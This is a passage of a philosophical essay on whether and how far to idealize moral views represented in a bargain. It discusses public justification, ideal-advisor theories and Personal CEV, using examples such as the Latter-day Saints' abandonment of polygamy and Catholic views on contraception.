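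The record will also contain inconsistencies. In Pew's 2025 survey, 53 percent of weekly Mass attenders said that the church should stick to its traditional teachings, and 72 percent said that it should allow birth control, so at least a quarter must have said both. They might be contradicting themselves, or they might not count the ban on birth control among the teachings that matter. Similarly, a person might give children priority in medicine and adults priority in politics, as Clatterbuck and colleagues point out. A recorder who forces such answers into one consistent scale is starting to correct the view.

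Social pressure is harder to detect. *Official Declaration 1* gives the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' own account of how it gave up polygamy. Members began the practice in the early 1840s, after a revelation to the church's founder, Joseph Smith. From the 1860s to the 1880s the US government passed laws against it, and the Supreme Court upheld them. In September 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, issued a statement, which the church accepted as binding on October 6. In it he gave his "advice" to refrain from any marriage forbidden by the law of the land, but that advice concerns conduct and leaves open whether polygamy is wrong.

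Woodruff's explanation of the change gives reason to doubt that the members' real view was still the old one and that the government had forced them to hide it. He did ask them to weigh continuing the practice against the loss of the temples, the imprisonment of their leaders and the confiscation of property. But Book of Mormon Central (2021) also quotes him as saying that he would have accepted prison and the loss of the temples "had not the God of heaven commanded me to do what I did do". According to Utah Education Network's *Manifesto (Plural Marriage)*, he had withstood severe pressure before, and he explained that this time he felt divinely inspired.

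A recorder in 1891 would have had no neutral way to choose between these readings. The views members professed at the time might have reflected a threat, but recording what they would have professed without the laws would have meant guessing, and overruling a prophet whose followers regarded revelation as a legitimate reason to change their minds. Private interviews might have helped, but they can't remove pressure that has already changed what people believe.

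### Why seat the view as held anyway

Despite these defects, adherents can recognize a view recorded as they hold it. The recorder can show them the description and ask whether it matches their view. This check matters because outsiders often get their opponents' views wrong. Asking adherents about choices is a better test than asking them about descriptions. In the land example, a nature lover could approve the ranking of land uses and still lose all the wild land because of the numbers behind it. Asking whether she would accept that outcome would reveal the mistake.

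Adherents can also object during the bargaining. If a representative of nature lovers agrees to a new town, they can ask for her reasons and judge whether those reasons make sense given what they believe. An idealized view offers them less protection, because the idealizer can always reply that they would agree if they had thought longer.

Finally, living people can consent to a deal and then keep it. The Latter-day Saints' acceptance of Woodruff's statement in October 1890 bound them in a way that an outsider's theory of their deeper beliefs could not. But they accepted it under threat of prison and confiscation, and consent can prove little when the penalties for refusing are severe.

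Consent also needs someone with the authority to give it. The pope can speak for the church as an institution, but most American Catholics would disagree with him about contraception, and Americans outside the church who oppose contraception never chose him to speak for them. A representative picked by factor analysis has even less authority to consent. Adherents also can't consent on behalf of outsiders whom their view would harm, such as the people the farmer Joe wanted to enslave.

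Even genuine consent can go out of date. American Catholics' support for allowing birth control is somewhat higher than it was about a decade ago, while Gallup found in 2026 that acceptance of birth control among all Americans had fallen. A permanent deal based on either survey would bind people who may think differently in twenty years. Consent can also rest on a mistake, like the nature lovers' false belief about rare birds, and philosophers disagree about how much to correct for such mistakes.

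## Whether to correct a view, and how far

Oesterheld introduces idealization in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* with an example. Steve is holding a glass of clear liquid, and a thirsty woman asks to drink from it, not knowing that it contains poison. Oesterheld expects most people to say that Steve should refuse. The woman's stated preference is to drink, but her idealized preference, the one she would have if she knew about the poison, is not to.

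Correction looks easy here, partly because nobody disputes the fact and the woman would thank Steve a moment later. Correcting a moral view is rarely this simple. An idealizer needs to know what justifies correcting a view, since a reason to remove a false belief about poison may not be a reason to add the results of fifty years of reflection.

### Why correct a view at all

Philosophers have argued about this mainly in connection with subjectivism, the theory that things are good for a person because she has the right kind of desire for them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not realizing that they are incompatible and that marrying him would make her unhappy. Most subjectivists therefore say that her good depends on what she would want if she were well informed.

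David Enoch challenged this move in *Why Idealize?* (2005). It makes sense for someone who wants to know the time to charge her watch's battery, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong and there would be no point in charging the battery. Subjectivists think that desires make things good, much as the reading would determine the time in that case. So they can't defend idealization by saying that informed desires are more accurate.

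Enoch considered other defenses of idealization. He agreed that informed desires give more plausible verdicts, but thought this was only a patch, because many different theories could be adjusted to do the same. People also seem to idealize in everyday life, since they try to imagine something more fully when they are unsure whether it would be good for them. Enoch explained this by saying that most people assume, perhaps wrongly, that value exists independently of their desires. He allowed that subjectivists could escape the problem by admitting that they are replacing the ordinary idea of value with a new one. Otherwise they must choose between a theory based on actual desires, which has a clear rationale but gives bad verdicts, and one based on informed desires, which gives better verdicts but has no rationale.

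Sobel replies with the example of a taste test. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, an experimenter might clean her palate between samples, change the order and make sure she is equally hungry each time. The experimenter doesn't need to know the right answer to take these precautions. They let the taster learn what each flavor is really like, and her preference then settles which is her favorite. In Sobel's view, idealization does the same for larger choices, and the facts it tracks are ordinary ones about what an option would be like. A desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option at all.

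Enoch also argued that subjectivists should start from actual desires, because they want a person's good to be connected to her as she is now. Sobel answers that an informed desire can provide this connection. If a man would love butter pecan ice cream, it suits him even if he has never wanted any. Travelers ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be odd for them not to ask for fear that the resulting desires would be alien to them.

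Enoch was not persuaded, and in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* he again objected to theorists who explain value by people's responses but count only some of those responses. Part of the disagreement is whether Sobel's rationale comes from within subjectivism. A critic can grant that an informed desire fits its object better and still ask why it should have more authority. Sobel thinks the answer is part of the theory. If a person benefits from something because she wants it, it matters whether that thing is what she really wants.

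Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, defends idealization by comparing reasons for action with colors. Suppose that being green consists in looking green to ordinary perceivers in normal light. Color then depends on people's responses, but someone who sees a lettuce under a red lamp can still be wrong about its color. So responses can help constitute a fact even if only those made in good conditions count. Enoch might reply that most people take reasons to be objective. Jurjako answers that science could justify revising that belief, as it arguably has for color, and that surveys leave it unclear whether most people hold it. On this account, idealization is justified because we need to distinguish what seems to be a reason from what is one.

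Jurjako's argument shows that correction can make sense even if value depends on attitudes, but not which corrections to make. People broadly agree on what counts as normal light, but they have no comparable agreement about the right conditions for judging right and wrong. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has proposed a third position, that subjectivism does require idealizing people's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists think. Dorsey argues that both sides have overlooked the different roles idealization can play.

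### What each argument supports in a bargain

Enoch uses the watch example to object to subjectivists, but it also supports correcting a view that has a seat because it might be true. A person who sets up a moral parliament normally assumes that there is a right answer she doesn't know. Each view is then like a watch that may be running slow, so it makes sense to correct it. But she consults several watches because she doesn't know which of them is right, and she learns nothing from them if she sets each one to match her own.

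When a view gets a seat for reasons of fairness rather than accuracy, Sobel's argument fits better than the watch. The nature lovers who were wrong about rare birds were judging managed land as they falsely imagined it. But Sobel's argument concerns a person's own good and relies on what an option would be like for her. A nature lover can learn from an accurate forecast how much she would enjoy walking in a managed forest, but not whether a forest that nobody visits has value. Likewise, Paul VI was not predicting anyone's experiences when he condemned contraception. Applied to moral views, Sobel's argument therefore justifies correcting mistakes about what the judged thing is like, and little more. Jurjako's distinction between seeming and being adds something, because most adherents accept that they can be wrong, and a correction that they would themselves count as fixing an error respects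 their view.

If the purpose is only to gain from cooperation, a corrected view is useful only for predicting how people will act. If Paul, the meat eater in Ord's example, is likely to learn next year that animals suffer, Victoria should hesitate before paying him for a decade of vegetarianism.

Regan Reitsma, whose view Jurjako discusses, argues that reasons come from people's actual desires, without idealization. In an example both take from Bernard Williams, a man wants a gin and tonic but the bartender hands him a glass of petrol. Reitsma can explain why the man shouldn't drink it without imagining a wiser version of him, because the man wants gin and drinking petrol is not a way to get it. A negotiator could apply this approach by taking the adherents' aims as they are and using accurate information about how to achieve them. Jurjako replies that Reitsma has reintroduced idealization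 by talking about what is advisable for the man, since advice has to come from someone better informed.

### A ladder of corrections

The mildest kind of correction replaces false factual beliefs, as with the poisoned water. Oesterheld also considers people who find eating meat acceptable but don't know how similar animal minds are to human ones, or what happens in factory farms. Learning about the petrol changes only how the drinker pursues his aim, but learning about animals may change what a person cares about, so correcting a fact can change the core of a view. Some factual beliefs are also part of the core. Many Latter-day Saints accepted the end of polygamy because they believed that God had commanded it. An idealizer who thought no revelation had occurred could delete this belief as a factual error, and much of the view with it.

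The next step up the ladder is to remove inconsistency. Suppose a man holds three judgments:

- It is wrong to make animals suffer merely for pleasure.
- Buying factory-farmed bacon makes animals suffer merely for pleasure.
- Buying factory-farmed bacon is not wrong.

The judgments can't all be true, but giving up any one of them removes the inconsistency. So there are at least three consistent ways to repair the view, and only one of them condemns buying the bacon.

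Some apparent contradictions come from thinking about a subject in two different ways. Many people favor legalizing cannabis, but Oesterheld expects a good number of them would be uncomfortable if a spouse or daughter started smoking it regularly. Psychologists have found that people tend to think abstractly about distant matters and concretely about close ones. An idealizer could treat either attitude as the mistake. Abstract thinking seems to free people from knee-jerk reactions, but it is also associated with overconfidence, and someone who thinks only in the abstract may fail to picture a situation properly. Oesterheld doubts that either kind of thinking is better in general, and suspects many people would not want an idealizer to remove the difference between their abstract and concrete attitudes.

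A bolder idealizer could add arguments that the adherents have not considered, such as two well-known ones that Oesterheld mentions. In the drowning child argument, a person who would ruin her clothes to save a child in a pond has to explain why she doesn't give a similar amount to save a child abroad. In the original position, people choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Both arguments have changed people's minds without adding new facts about the world.

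Adding arguments creates problems that correcting facts mostly avoids. Some arguments persuade by trickery, and Oesterheld gives the extreme case of a scripture that hypnotizes its readers. The order of arguments also matters, because a person who hears one first may settle on a position and resist everything she hears later. Oesterheld cites Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), who found that the order of thought experiments affects even philosophers' judgments. Five arguments can be presented in 120 orders, so a view might have several idealized versions, with nothing in the view itself to determine which one to use.

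Long reflection is a further step, and it involves more than hearing many arguments, because a person who reflects for decades also has new experiences and comes to care about new things. It can change her without revealing any mistake. One of Reitsma's objections is that if the man who wanted a gin and tonic thought hard about dishonest waiters, he might become so frightened that he never wanted to drink in a bar again. It is hard to see why this new fear should decide what he has reason to do now. Similarly, an environmentalist might lose her love of forests over fifty years of thought without finding out that she had been wrong to love them.

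The strongest idealizations change people's capacities, for example by giving them flawless logic or the ability to feel exactly what every starving deer in a forest feels. Such changes can lead to conclusions that don't suit the people they are meant for. Jurjako borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Smith, in which a squash player loses so badly that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A perfectly calm version of him would shake his opponent's hand. But if the angry player tried that, he might hit the man, so he should probably just leave the court. Smith concludes that people should do what their idealized selves would advise, which may differ from what those selves would do. Someone who idealizes a view to represent it in a bargain faces the same choice, since a wiser adherent might want one thing for a world of people like herself and another for the actual adherents.

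An idealized view usually stops being recognizable as the adherents' own once the idealizer adds arguments they have not considered. Adherents who learn that rare birds thrive on managed land can see why their judgment of that land should change. They can also see that two of their judgments conflict, though they may not agree on which to give up. But the idealizer has to guess whether a new argument would persuade them, and those who have never heard it will not recognize the conclusion as their own.

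Other people would draw the line elsewhere. Someone whose view rests on revelation might reject even the first "factual" correction. A philosopher might say that following good arguments is part of her view, so a version that ignored them would misrepresent her. People often change their minds after an argument and regard the new opinion as fully their own. A correction's place on the ladder is also a poor guide to how much it changes a view, since a single fact can destroy one view while another may survive decades of reflection almost intact.

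### How far: the debate over public justification

Political philosophers have worked out the question of how far to correct a view in the most detail, because they need to say when a government may force citizens to obey a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states the basic principle that a coercive law is publicly justified if and only if each member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. Many theorists allow these reasons to differ from person to person, and in this respect public justification resembles a bargain between moral views. A woman with apples and a man with bananas can both have good reason to trade, even if each finds the other's tastes baffling.

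Theorists then have to decide what reasons each citizen has, and they have proposed roughly three levels of correction.

Justificatory populism counts a law as justified only if every citizen finds it acceptable given what they now believe and want, including their errors. Its attraction is that nobody has to obey a law for reasons that belong to an imagined person. But, as the philosopher Gerald Gaus pointed out, people may refuse to agree because they are stubborn, selfish, lazy or confused. Suppose one citizen in a thousand would reject any given law out of stubbornness. In a town of 10,000 people, the chance that nobody rejects it is about 1 in 22,000, so the town could justify almost no laws. Populism also seems to require asking everyone before deciding whether a law is legitimate.

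The problem is milder in a bargain between moral views, because a stubborn individual does not get her own seat. But it remains, since the Nash rule gives every seat something close to a veto, and under populism there are no grounds for questioning the scores behind that veto.

Radical idealization, at the other extreme, gives citizens perfect rationality, full information, or both. Its appeal is that the resulting reasons don't rest on ignorance or bad logic, and it is hard to see why anyone would prefer reasons that do. It could also bring agreement, since many theorists expect that people who know the same facts and reason perfectly will tend to reach similar conclusions. John Rawls gave full rationality to the imagined parties who choose principles of justice, partly so that they would agree. He also withheld information that might bias them. His device would be little use for filling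 a seat, because his parties do not know their own moral and religious convictions, which are what a seat is supposed to represent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two main objections to full rationality. First, the idea may make no sense for creatures with limited minds, who could never check all their beliefs and values against one another. Philosophers have raised related doubts about a fully informed self. Second, even if the idea makes sense, the ideal citizens' reasons may be so far from what real citizens believe that real citizens could not accept them after thinking it over, and a society that rested on such reasons might be unstable. The promised agreement also has a drawback for anyone organizing a bargain, since there would be nothing left to bargain about if full information and perfect reasoning brought all views together.

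Moderate idealization assumes only that people have adequate information and reason fairly well. It removes the more obvious errors but tries to stay close to what people actually believe. Gaus and Kevin Vallier are its main defenders, and critics object that it idealizes either too little or too much. Brennan (2018), in *Public Reason and Idealization*, quotes the philosopher Jonathan Quong on this dilemma. With too little idealization, a society may be unable to justify even a ban on racial discrimination, because some citizens would still have reasons to reject it. With too much, it is unclear in what sense anyone has justified the law to real people, and the theorist might as well say that the law is right and those who disagree are mistaken. Brennan thinks even Gaus's mild version fails, because it would still impose policies on most people without answering their actual reasons.

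Theorists also idealize citizens as reasonable, which changes their dispositions as well as their beliefs. In Rawls's account, reasonable citizens offer one another justifications, accept that thoughtful people will disagree, and oppose repressing other reasonable views. Applied to Joe, the farmer in Tomasik's essay who defends slavery, this idealization would eliminate his view. Many people would welcome that result, but it would be more honest to say that the bargain excludes Joe's view than to say that it represents an idealized version of it.

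### Does idealization disrespect real people?

Nicholas Wolterstorff and Enoch have objected that idealization defeats the purpose of public justification, which is to show people respect by giving them reasons they can accept. If the government justifies a law to an idealized version of a citizen, the actual citizen may still reject it, and the police will enforce it against her anyway. She may also have no reason to care what her idealized counterpart thinks. Telling her that she "really" accepts the law can seem worse than admitting that she was outvoted.

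The objection applies to the land example, in which a welfare sympathizer's version of the nature view did well and the actual adherents scored 0. The organizer could have told the adherents that they were well represented, but it would have been more respectful to tell them that they had lost.

Gaus replied to Enoch in 2015, and his wider theory contains a response to the charge, because he asks when people may make moral demands on one another, with or without the police. People who demand something of a neighbor usually resent her if she ignores them. That resentment makes little sense if she could not have seen any reason to comply, and more sense if she could have seen one after some thought. So Gaus idealizes, but he ties each person's reasons to what she could work out from her own starting point. The real citizen could become her idealized counterpart with moderate effort, which answers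 the complaint that the counterpart is a stranger. It does not fully answer the complaint about force, because a citizen who has not yet done the thinking still has to obey a law that she rejects.

Vallier thinks idealization can survive the objection if it meets two conditions. The idealizer's standards, such as what counts as good reasoning or adequate information, must be grounded in commitments that a large majority of the public already has. And the idealizer must not attribute reasons to citizens that stray too far from their actual commitments.

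The condition about shared standards rules out many corrections. Suppose nearly everyone accepts that people should give up beliefs that clear evidence contradicts, but only philosophers accept that simpler moral theories are better. An idealizer could then correct the nature lovers' mistake about rare birds, but could not rebuild their scattered judgments into a tidy theory, even if the idealizer found that theory appealing.

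Whether the condition protects a minority depends on who counts as the public. In 1891, most Latter-day Saints accepted revelation as a good reason to change a moral view, but most other Americans would not have accepted the Latter-day Saint prophet's revelations as one. The idealizer could therefore remove these reasons from the Latter-day Saints' view if the public is the whole country, but not if it is only the Latter-day Saints.

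Theorists of public justification face a similar choice. Some count a citizen's reason if others can see that her own standards justify it, even if they don't share those standards. Others count it only if it is justified by standards that everyone shares. When the purpose of a seat is fairness, the adherents' own standards seem the better choice, because each party will use its own standards to judge whether it was fairly represented. When the purpose is to find the truth, relying on each view's own standards would leave a view with bad standards uncorrected.

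### Can "too far" be made precise?

Vallier's other condition depends on a distance. One way to measure it is to add up how far the idealizer has moved the view's values. In the land example, correcting the mistake about birds moved them by 0.2 in total, and a welfare sympathizer's full idealization moved them by 2.2. So far the measure works well, since it is much smaller for the honest correction than for the takeover.

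The measure fails to separate manipulation from honest correction in two other changes. A biased idealizer raised only the value of settled land, from 0 to 0.5, and that was enough to turn all the land over to settlement. Correcting a false belief that settlement would wipe out a rare species might raise the same value further, from 0 to 0.9. Any limit on the size of the change that was strict enough to block the manipulation would also block the correction.

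Measuring the effect on the bargain doesn't solve the problem either, because both changes lead to complete settlement and leave the view as held with a score of 0. The changes differ in their reasons, which can't be identified by comparing numbers.

According to *Scientific Facts in the Space of Public Reason*, a philosophy dissertation that Vallier supervised, Gaus and Vallier let the idealizer attribute to a real citizen only the beliefs she could reach from what she now believes and values, by sound deliberation and with a "reasonable" amount of effort. This limit has the advantage of depending on reasons. Facts about the rare species that adherents could check in an afternoon fall well within it, but a conclusion that would take them fifty years to reach probably doesn't.

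However, the effort needed depends on a person's surroundings. The dissertation describes people who have absorbed misinformation about vaccines from social media and like-minded groups. Someone who believes that medical experts lie will not treat their testimony as evidence, so sound reasoning from her current beliefs may never lead her to trust vaccines. Another person with exactly the same values but different friends could come to trust them in ten minutes. Moderate idealization would correct only the second person's view. The dissertation concludes that the models of Gaus and Vallier can't justify an acceptable vaccination policy.

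As a remedy, the dissertation proposes an exclusion principle. Policymakers may disregard a deeply held empirical belief if it contradicts the consensus of relevant experts in a mature science, even when the belief survives moderate idealization. This gives a fairly clear rule for one kind of mistake, without claiming that the person would have changed her mind. But it allows a correction no matter how far the belief is from what she could work out for herself. It also covers only empirical beliefs. Ethics has no mature science whose experts agree, so the principle does not help decide which arguments to add to a view or how long to imagine people reflecting.

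Another possibility is to let the adherents decide what is too far. Oesterheld suggests that people have meta-preferences, meaning preferences about how others may change or idealize their views, and that an idealizer should follow them. A scientist might welcome any correction that follows from evidence, while a monk might accept only those that his order's tradition allows. The limit would then differ from view to view, which seems fair. Oesterheld concedes that this solves the problem only in theory, because it is very hard to find out what idealization others would approve. It is especially hard in his case because he is writing about cooperation with beings in distant parts of the universe, whom nobody can question, but the organizers of a bargain on Earth could ask the adherents.

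They would have to ask before the change, because someone who has already read the hypnotic scripture will approve of what it did to her. Approval also counts for more if it covers a general kind of change, such as having one's factual mistakes corrected. The woman who asked for Steve's glass would surely agree to that.

Small steps are harder to guard against. Adherents might approve a series of modest changes, one at a time, and end up with a view they would have rejected at the start. If each step kept 95 percent of the original judgments that remained, fewer than half would be left after 14 steps. An organizer could limit the total change as well as each step, but that would bring back the difficulty of measuring distance. A person's answers about idealization may also conflict. Someone who says she wants others to correct her mistakes may object to every correction they offer, and it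 is not obvious whether an idealizer should follow her general wish or her specific objections.

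## Objections to the ideal advisor

When adherents give conflicting answers about how others may correct their view, one option is to ask what wiser versions of them would say. An ideal advisor is an imagined version of a person who is fully informed and rational, and according to one philosophical theory, its advice determines what is good for the actual person. If the theory worked, an organizer could fill the view's seat in the bargain by finding out what the adherents' ideal advisors would want.

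Critics have objected to the theory for decades, mostly as an account of one person's good. Some of their objections are weaker when applied to a moral view that many people share, and others are stronger.

### Brandt's and Railton's versions

A person's actual desires can mislead her, so full-information theories start from informed desires. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) traces what else philosophers had to add. Information is useless to a person who can't understand it, so the theory gives her the mental capacity to do so. She can't learn from facts about two films how each would affect her, so it gives her experience of them. Finally, it gives her enough rationality to choose good means to her ends.

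Richard Brandt's 1979 version relies on a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly pictures the information relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible, and the desire is rational if it survives. If a smoker's craving fades after he repeatedly pictures lung disease, the craving was not rational.

Brandt then built an account of morality on this idea, which Adler (2016) quotes in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*. On this account, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any moral code that all fully rational people would tend to support for the agent's society. Brandt saw that fully rational people might support different codes, and suggested that "wrong" could then refer to the code the speaker would support if she were fully rational.

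Peter Railton noticed that a fully informed person has different needs from an ordinary one. A woman who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows. In Shemmer's example, a laborer's informed self has learned mathematics and longs to work on a hard problem, which has little to do with what would make the laborer's life go well. Railton therefore imagined a person, A, and an informed self, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. He defined A's good as whatever A+ would want A to want or pursue in A's actual situation. If A is the laborer, A+ might love mathematics and still advise him to learn carpentry.

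For morality, Railton replaced the single advisor with a group. On his account, an act is wrong if people in general would disapprove of allowing it in their basic scheme of cooperation, supposing they had full information and cared impartially about everyone affected. A shared moral view fits neither account well, because it has more than one adherent but its adherents are not people in general. Some moral views, such as one built on family loyalty, also reject impartiality.

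### Too many voices

Sobel, who later defended idealization with his taste test, published four objections to the ideal advisor in 1994. One is that a person has too many advisors, because her informed self's outlook would change with age, as her own does. A woman's informed self at 25 might want her to travel, while her informed self at 60 might want her to live near her sister. Picking one age seems arbitrary. Combining the advice requires some way to weigh one preference against the other, and there is little reason to hope that the advisors of every age would agree.

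One answer is that neither life is better. A reader of *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument by the writer Gwern, points out that a good definition of baldness need not classify every head as bald or not. A theory of well-being could likewise leave some pairs of lives unranked. This is plausible for one person, who may well have several good lives open to her, but it doesn't help much in a bargain, because the Nash rule needs a score for every option.

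A shared view has even more voices than a single person does, because its adherents differ from one another as well as from their younger selves. But an organizer can count adherents and weight their advisors accordingly, whereas there is no comparable way to decide how many votes a woman's 25-year-old self should get against her 60-year-old self.

### Living every life

Two of Sobel's objections concern how the advisor could learn enough to compare lives. He argued that some lives can't be judged by anyone who hasn't lived them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. An advisor who lived every possible life in turn might remember being a monk while living as a gambler, and so would not learn what a gambler's life is like for someone who has known nothing else.

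Sobel thought the most promising solution was an advisor with amnesia. It lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and at the end recovers all its memories. But suddenly remembering years of prayer is different from praying for years, and the advisor will look back on its lives from a standpoint it had in none of them, so it may misjudge them. Sobel added that the process might drive the advisor insane.

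*Against utilitarianism* collects several replies:

- Anton Tupa argued that a judge can assess a life without taking up its point of view, because a person can know facts about an experience without having it.
- Stephen Campbell proposed comparing lives two at a time and using a point system to break ties. The ranking would be accurate without being perfectly precise, much like an ordinary person's ranking of ice cream flavors.
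- Gwern argued that Sobel requires an advisor who never errs. No method of judging lives could meet that standard in every imaginable case, so the argument would count equally against almost any moral theory.
- Mark Murphy suggested that a theory with a more modest information requirement might escape the objection altogether.

One reader of Gwern's summary also made a simpler objection: if Alice spends a day reading a good book and Bob spends it being attacked by baboons, surely anyone can tell whose day was better. Another reader replied that easy cases don't show that hard ones are solvable. Both points seem right. People often judge lives they have not lived, but they are least reliable when those lives differ greatly from their own.

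How much this objection matters for a moral view depends on what the view is about. Paul VI's condemnation of contraception includes no predictions about anyone's experiences, so an advisor could examine it without living as both a married layman and a priest. But the welfare view in the land example depends on how wild animals' lives feel. By Sobel's standard, its advisor would have to experience a winter as a starving deer and compare it with being human.

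### Better off dead

Sobel's fourth objection is that the advisor may be too superior to give good advice. An advisor who has known a vastly richer life might see the ordinary person the way most people would see themselves after a severe brain injury. It might conclude that she would be better off dead, even though her life is worth living.

Some invented numbers illustrate the advisor's mistake. Suppose the woman's life is worth 10, where a life worth 0 is no better than being dead. If the advisor had to take her place, it would remember the richer life it had lost, and its grief might lower the value of her life by 30, to −20. But the woman never had the richer life and does not grieve for it, so her own life is still worth 10. A fully informed advisor would know this and could correct for it, but it is less certain that it would, since people who understand that others are content with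 simple lives sometimes pity them anyway.

The advisor could also recommend that the woman be raised to its level instead of dying. That is sensible advice if she can be raised, but if she can't, she still needs to know how good her life is.

The objection that an ideal advisor might think the actual person better off dead doesn't apply directly to moral views, but a similar problem arises for views about which lives are worth creating. Total utilitarianism, for example, favors adding people whose lives are worth living. If its adherents' ideal advisors judged by the standard of their own wonderful lives, they might set the threshold for a life worth living above any ordinary human life. The representative of the idealized view would then prefer a future without ordinary people, although the actual adherents think most ordinary people are glad to be alive.

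### Advice from a stranger

Connie Rosati published two further arguments in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarizes in a review. The first is that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about, and an ideal advisor may care about other things. Norlin describes someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how this hurts them, but she may lack it herself. The wishes of an empathetic advisor may then not move her, just as a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary version of her adores it.

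Rosati did not think the advisor had to be the same person in the ordinary sense. As Shemmer reports, she allowed that its judgments could have authority as long as they addressed the concerns that made the person seek a better-informed view. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motivations include her ideals. If the blunt friend wishes she were kinder, an empathetic advisor addresses something she already cares about. This reply works only for people who have the relevant ideal, and some blunt people are proud of being blunt.

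Rosati's other argument is that nobody could be an ideal advisor. Appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others takes a different sort of person from appreciating a life of stubborn insensitivity. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that it would have no settled personality, and so no basis for preferring one life to the other. Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that such a being is hard to imagine. He also notes that both her arguments target the requirement that the advisor be fully informed. Rosati might accept the theory if each person's advisor knew only what that person was capable of learning.

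Shemmer argues that Railton's refinement creates another difficulty. Suppose John wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often. We learn from this what John wants, but not what is good for the neighbor. In the same way, the advisor's wishes for its ordinary self might reflect only its own goals, unless it follows some standard for adapting its advice to that self. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent won't provide this standard, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, which the theory was meant to explain.

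Shemmer illustrates the problem with an advisor who undergoes a religious conversion that its information permits but does not require. The advisor now wants its ordinary self to convert too, but the ordinary self can reasonably refuse. Shemmer proposes that the advice must at least be justifiable in principle to someone the ordinary self has good reason to trust. He concludes that even the best version of Railton's theory conflicts with common intuitions about well-being.

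Moral views pass from person to person more easily than tastes do. People learn them from parents, preachers and books, and Catholics who defer to the pope on contraception accept the judgment of someone quite unlike themselves. So the objection that an ideal advisor is too unlike the people it speaks for is weaker when the advisor represents a moral view than when it defines one person's good, at least when the view is included in the bargain because it might be true.

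If the seat in the bargain is meant to treat a view's adherents fairly, it matters more that the ideal advisor may seem strange to them. Forethought suspects, without survey evidence, that many people would find their reflective selves alien, and gives a plausible example. Someone buying her partner a birthday present might suspect that after countless years of thought she could no longer justify favoring her partner over strangers. Few people would change the present for that reason. Hearing the reflective self's arguments might not help either, since Forethought compares explaining them to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

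Shemmer's test could partly protect the adherents. Nature lovers who can't follow an argument about population biology might trust an ecologist who loves forests as they do, and an organizer could ask whether that ecologist finds the argument convincing. Religious views pose a harder problem, because it may take faith to appreciate a life of faith fully. An advisor who had to compare a religious view with its secular rivals from the inside would have to be several incompatible people at once, which is Rosati's problem.

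### A parliament of selves

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson answered Sobel by replacing the single advisor with a group. Their subject was Personal CEV, their term for one individual's volition extrapolated to better conditions. It derives from coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for basing an AI's goals on what humanity would want. In their model, a computer simulates many versions of a person, which start at different points in her life and develop along different paths. Some of these versions sit in a parliament like Bostrom's, where they vote on her choices and trade with one another.

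Muehlhauser and Williamson argue that the parliament avoids the first three of Sobel's objections. The woman's 25-year-old and 60-year-old selves can both have delegates, and the parliament has a procedure for settling their dispute. Each delegate lives only one life, so nobody needs amnesia and nobody can be driven insane by living all the lives. They concede that the fourth objection probably still applies, since delegates who have become far superior to the woman may think she would be better off dead.

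The parliament has its own problems. If Sobel is right that judging some lives requires living them, no delegate can compare all the available lives. If many of the simulated paths lead to madness, randomly selecting delegates could produce what Muehlhauser and Williamson call a vote by the mad. And a simulation detailed enough to be accurate might be a person, with moral claims on whoever runs it.

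The idealizer's choice of delegates also affects the vote. Suppose ten simulated versions of a woman went to university and one entered a convent. Those who went to university would outvote the one who entered the convent, though perhaps only because the idealizer ran more simulations of universities. In Bostrom's parliament, credences determine how many delegates each moral theory gets, but possible selves have no obvious counterpart to credences.

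The parliament does not answer Rosati's objection either. Many delegates can be as remote from the woman's concerns as one advisor, and they may have interests of their own, such as steering her toward a life that would make her more like them. Including versions of her that have changed only slightly would help, because they would still care about much of what she cares about now.

A shared moral view suits the model better in some respects. It has many adherents, so an organizer can draw delegates from different people as well as different paths, and the number of living adherents gives some basis for allocating delegates. But the result still depends on how the delegates' preferences are combined. In the land example, averaging two versions of the nature view led to some settlement, and letting them bargain separately led to much less.

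### Defining value and finding it out

Muehlhauser and Williamson have a more general defense. Brandt and Railton were trying to say what a person's good consists in, while Personal CEV is a method for estimating it. A strange case in which the advisor recommends death counts against a theory that defines a person's good, because such a theory has to give plausible answers in every case, but a method of estimation can fail in strange cases and still be worth using.

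The contrast may be too sharp, because if a person's good is vague in the way baldness is, part of Sobel's first objection may fail even against Brandt's and Railton's accounts.

The defense also assumes that there is something to estimate. If a person's good consists in happiness, for example, a parliament of her possible selves might predict fairly well what will make her happy. But if her good consists in whatever her idealized selves would want, the parliament can be accurate only if there is a fact about which idealized selves count and how to combine their preferences. That brings back the objections the distinction was supposed to avoid.

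A rough method of idealizing may be good enough for a view that has a seat in the bargain because it might be true. But when a view has a seat out of fairness to its adherents, the idealizer is claiming that they would come to hold the idealized version. That claim may be false, or it may be neither true nor false if their reflection could equally well have ended somewhere else.

### Where reflection leads

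Schwitzgebel and Cushman's findings on order effects are one reason to expect reflection to have several end points. They presented moral scenarios in varying orders to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. The scenarios tested well-known distinctions, such as the one between causing harm as a means and causing it as a side effect. Order affected the judgments of all three groups to a similar degree. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers went on to endorse, so it can shape a theory as well as a reaction to a single case.

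The study measured judgments made within one sitting, and decades of reflection might either wear such effects away or harden them.

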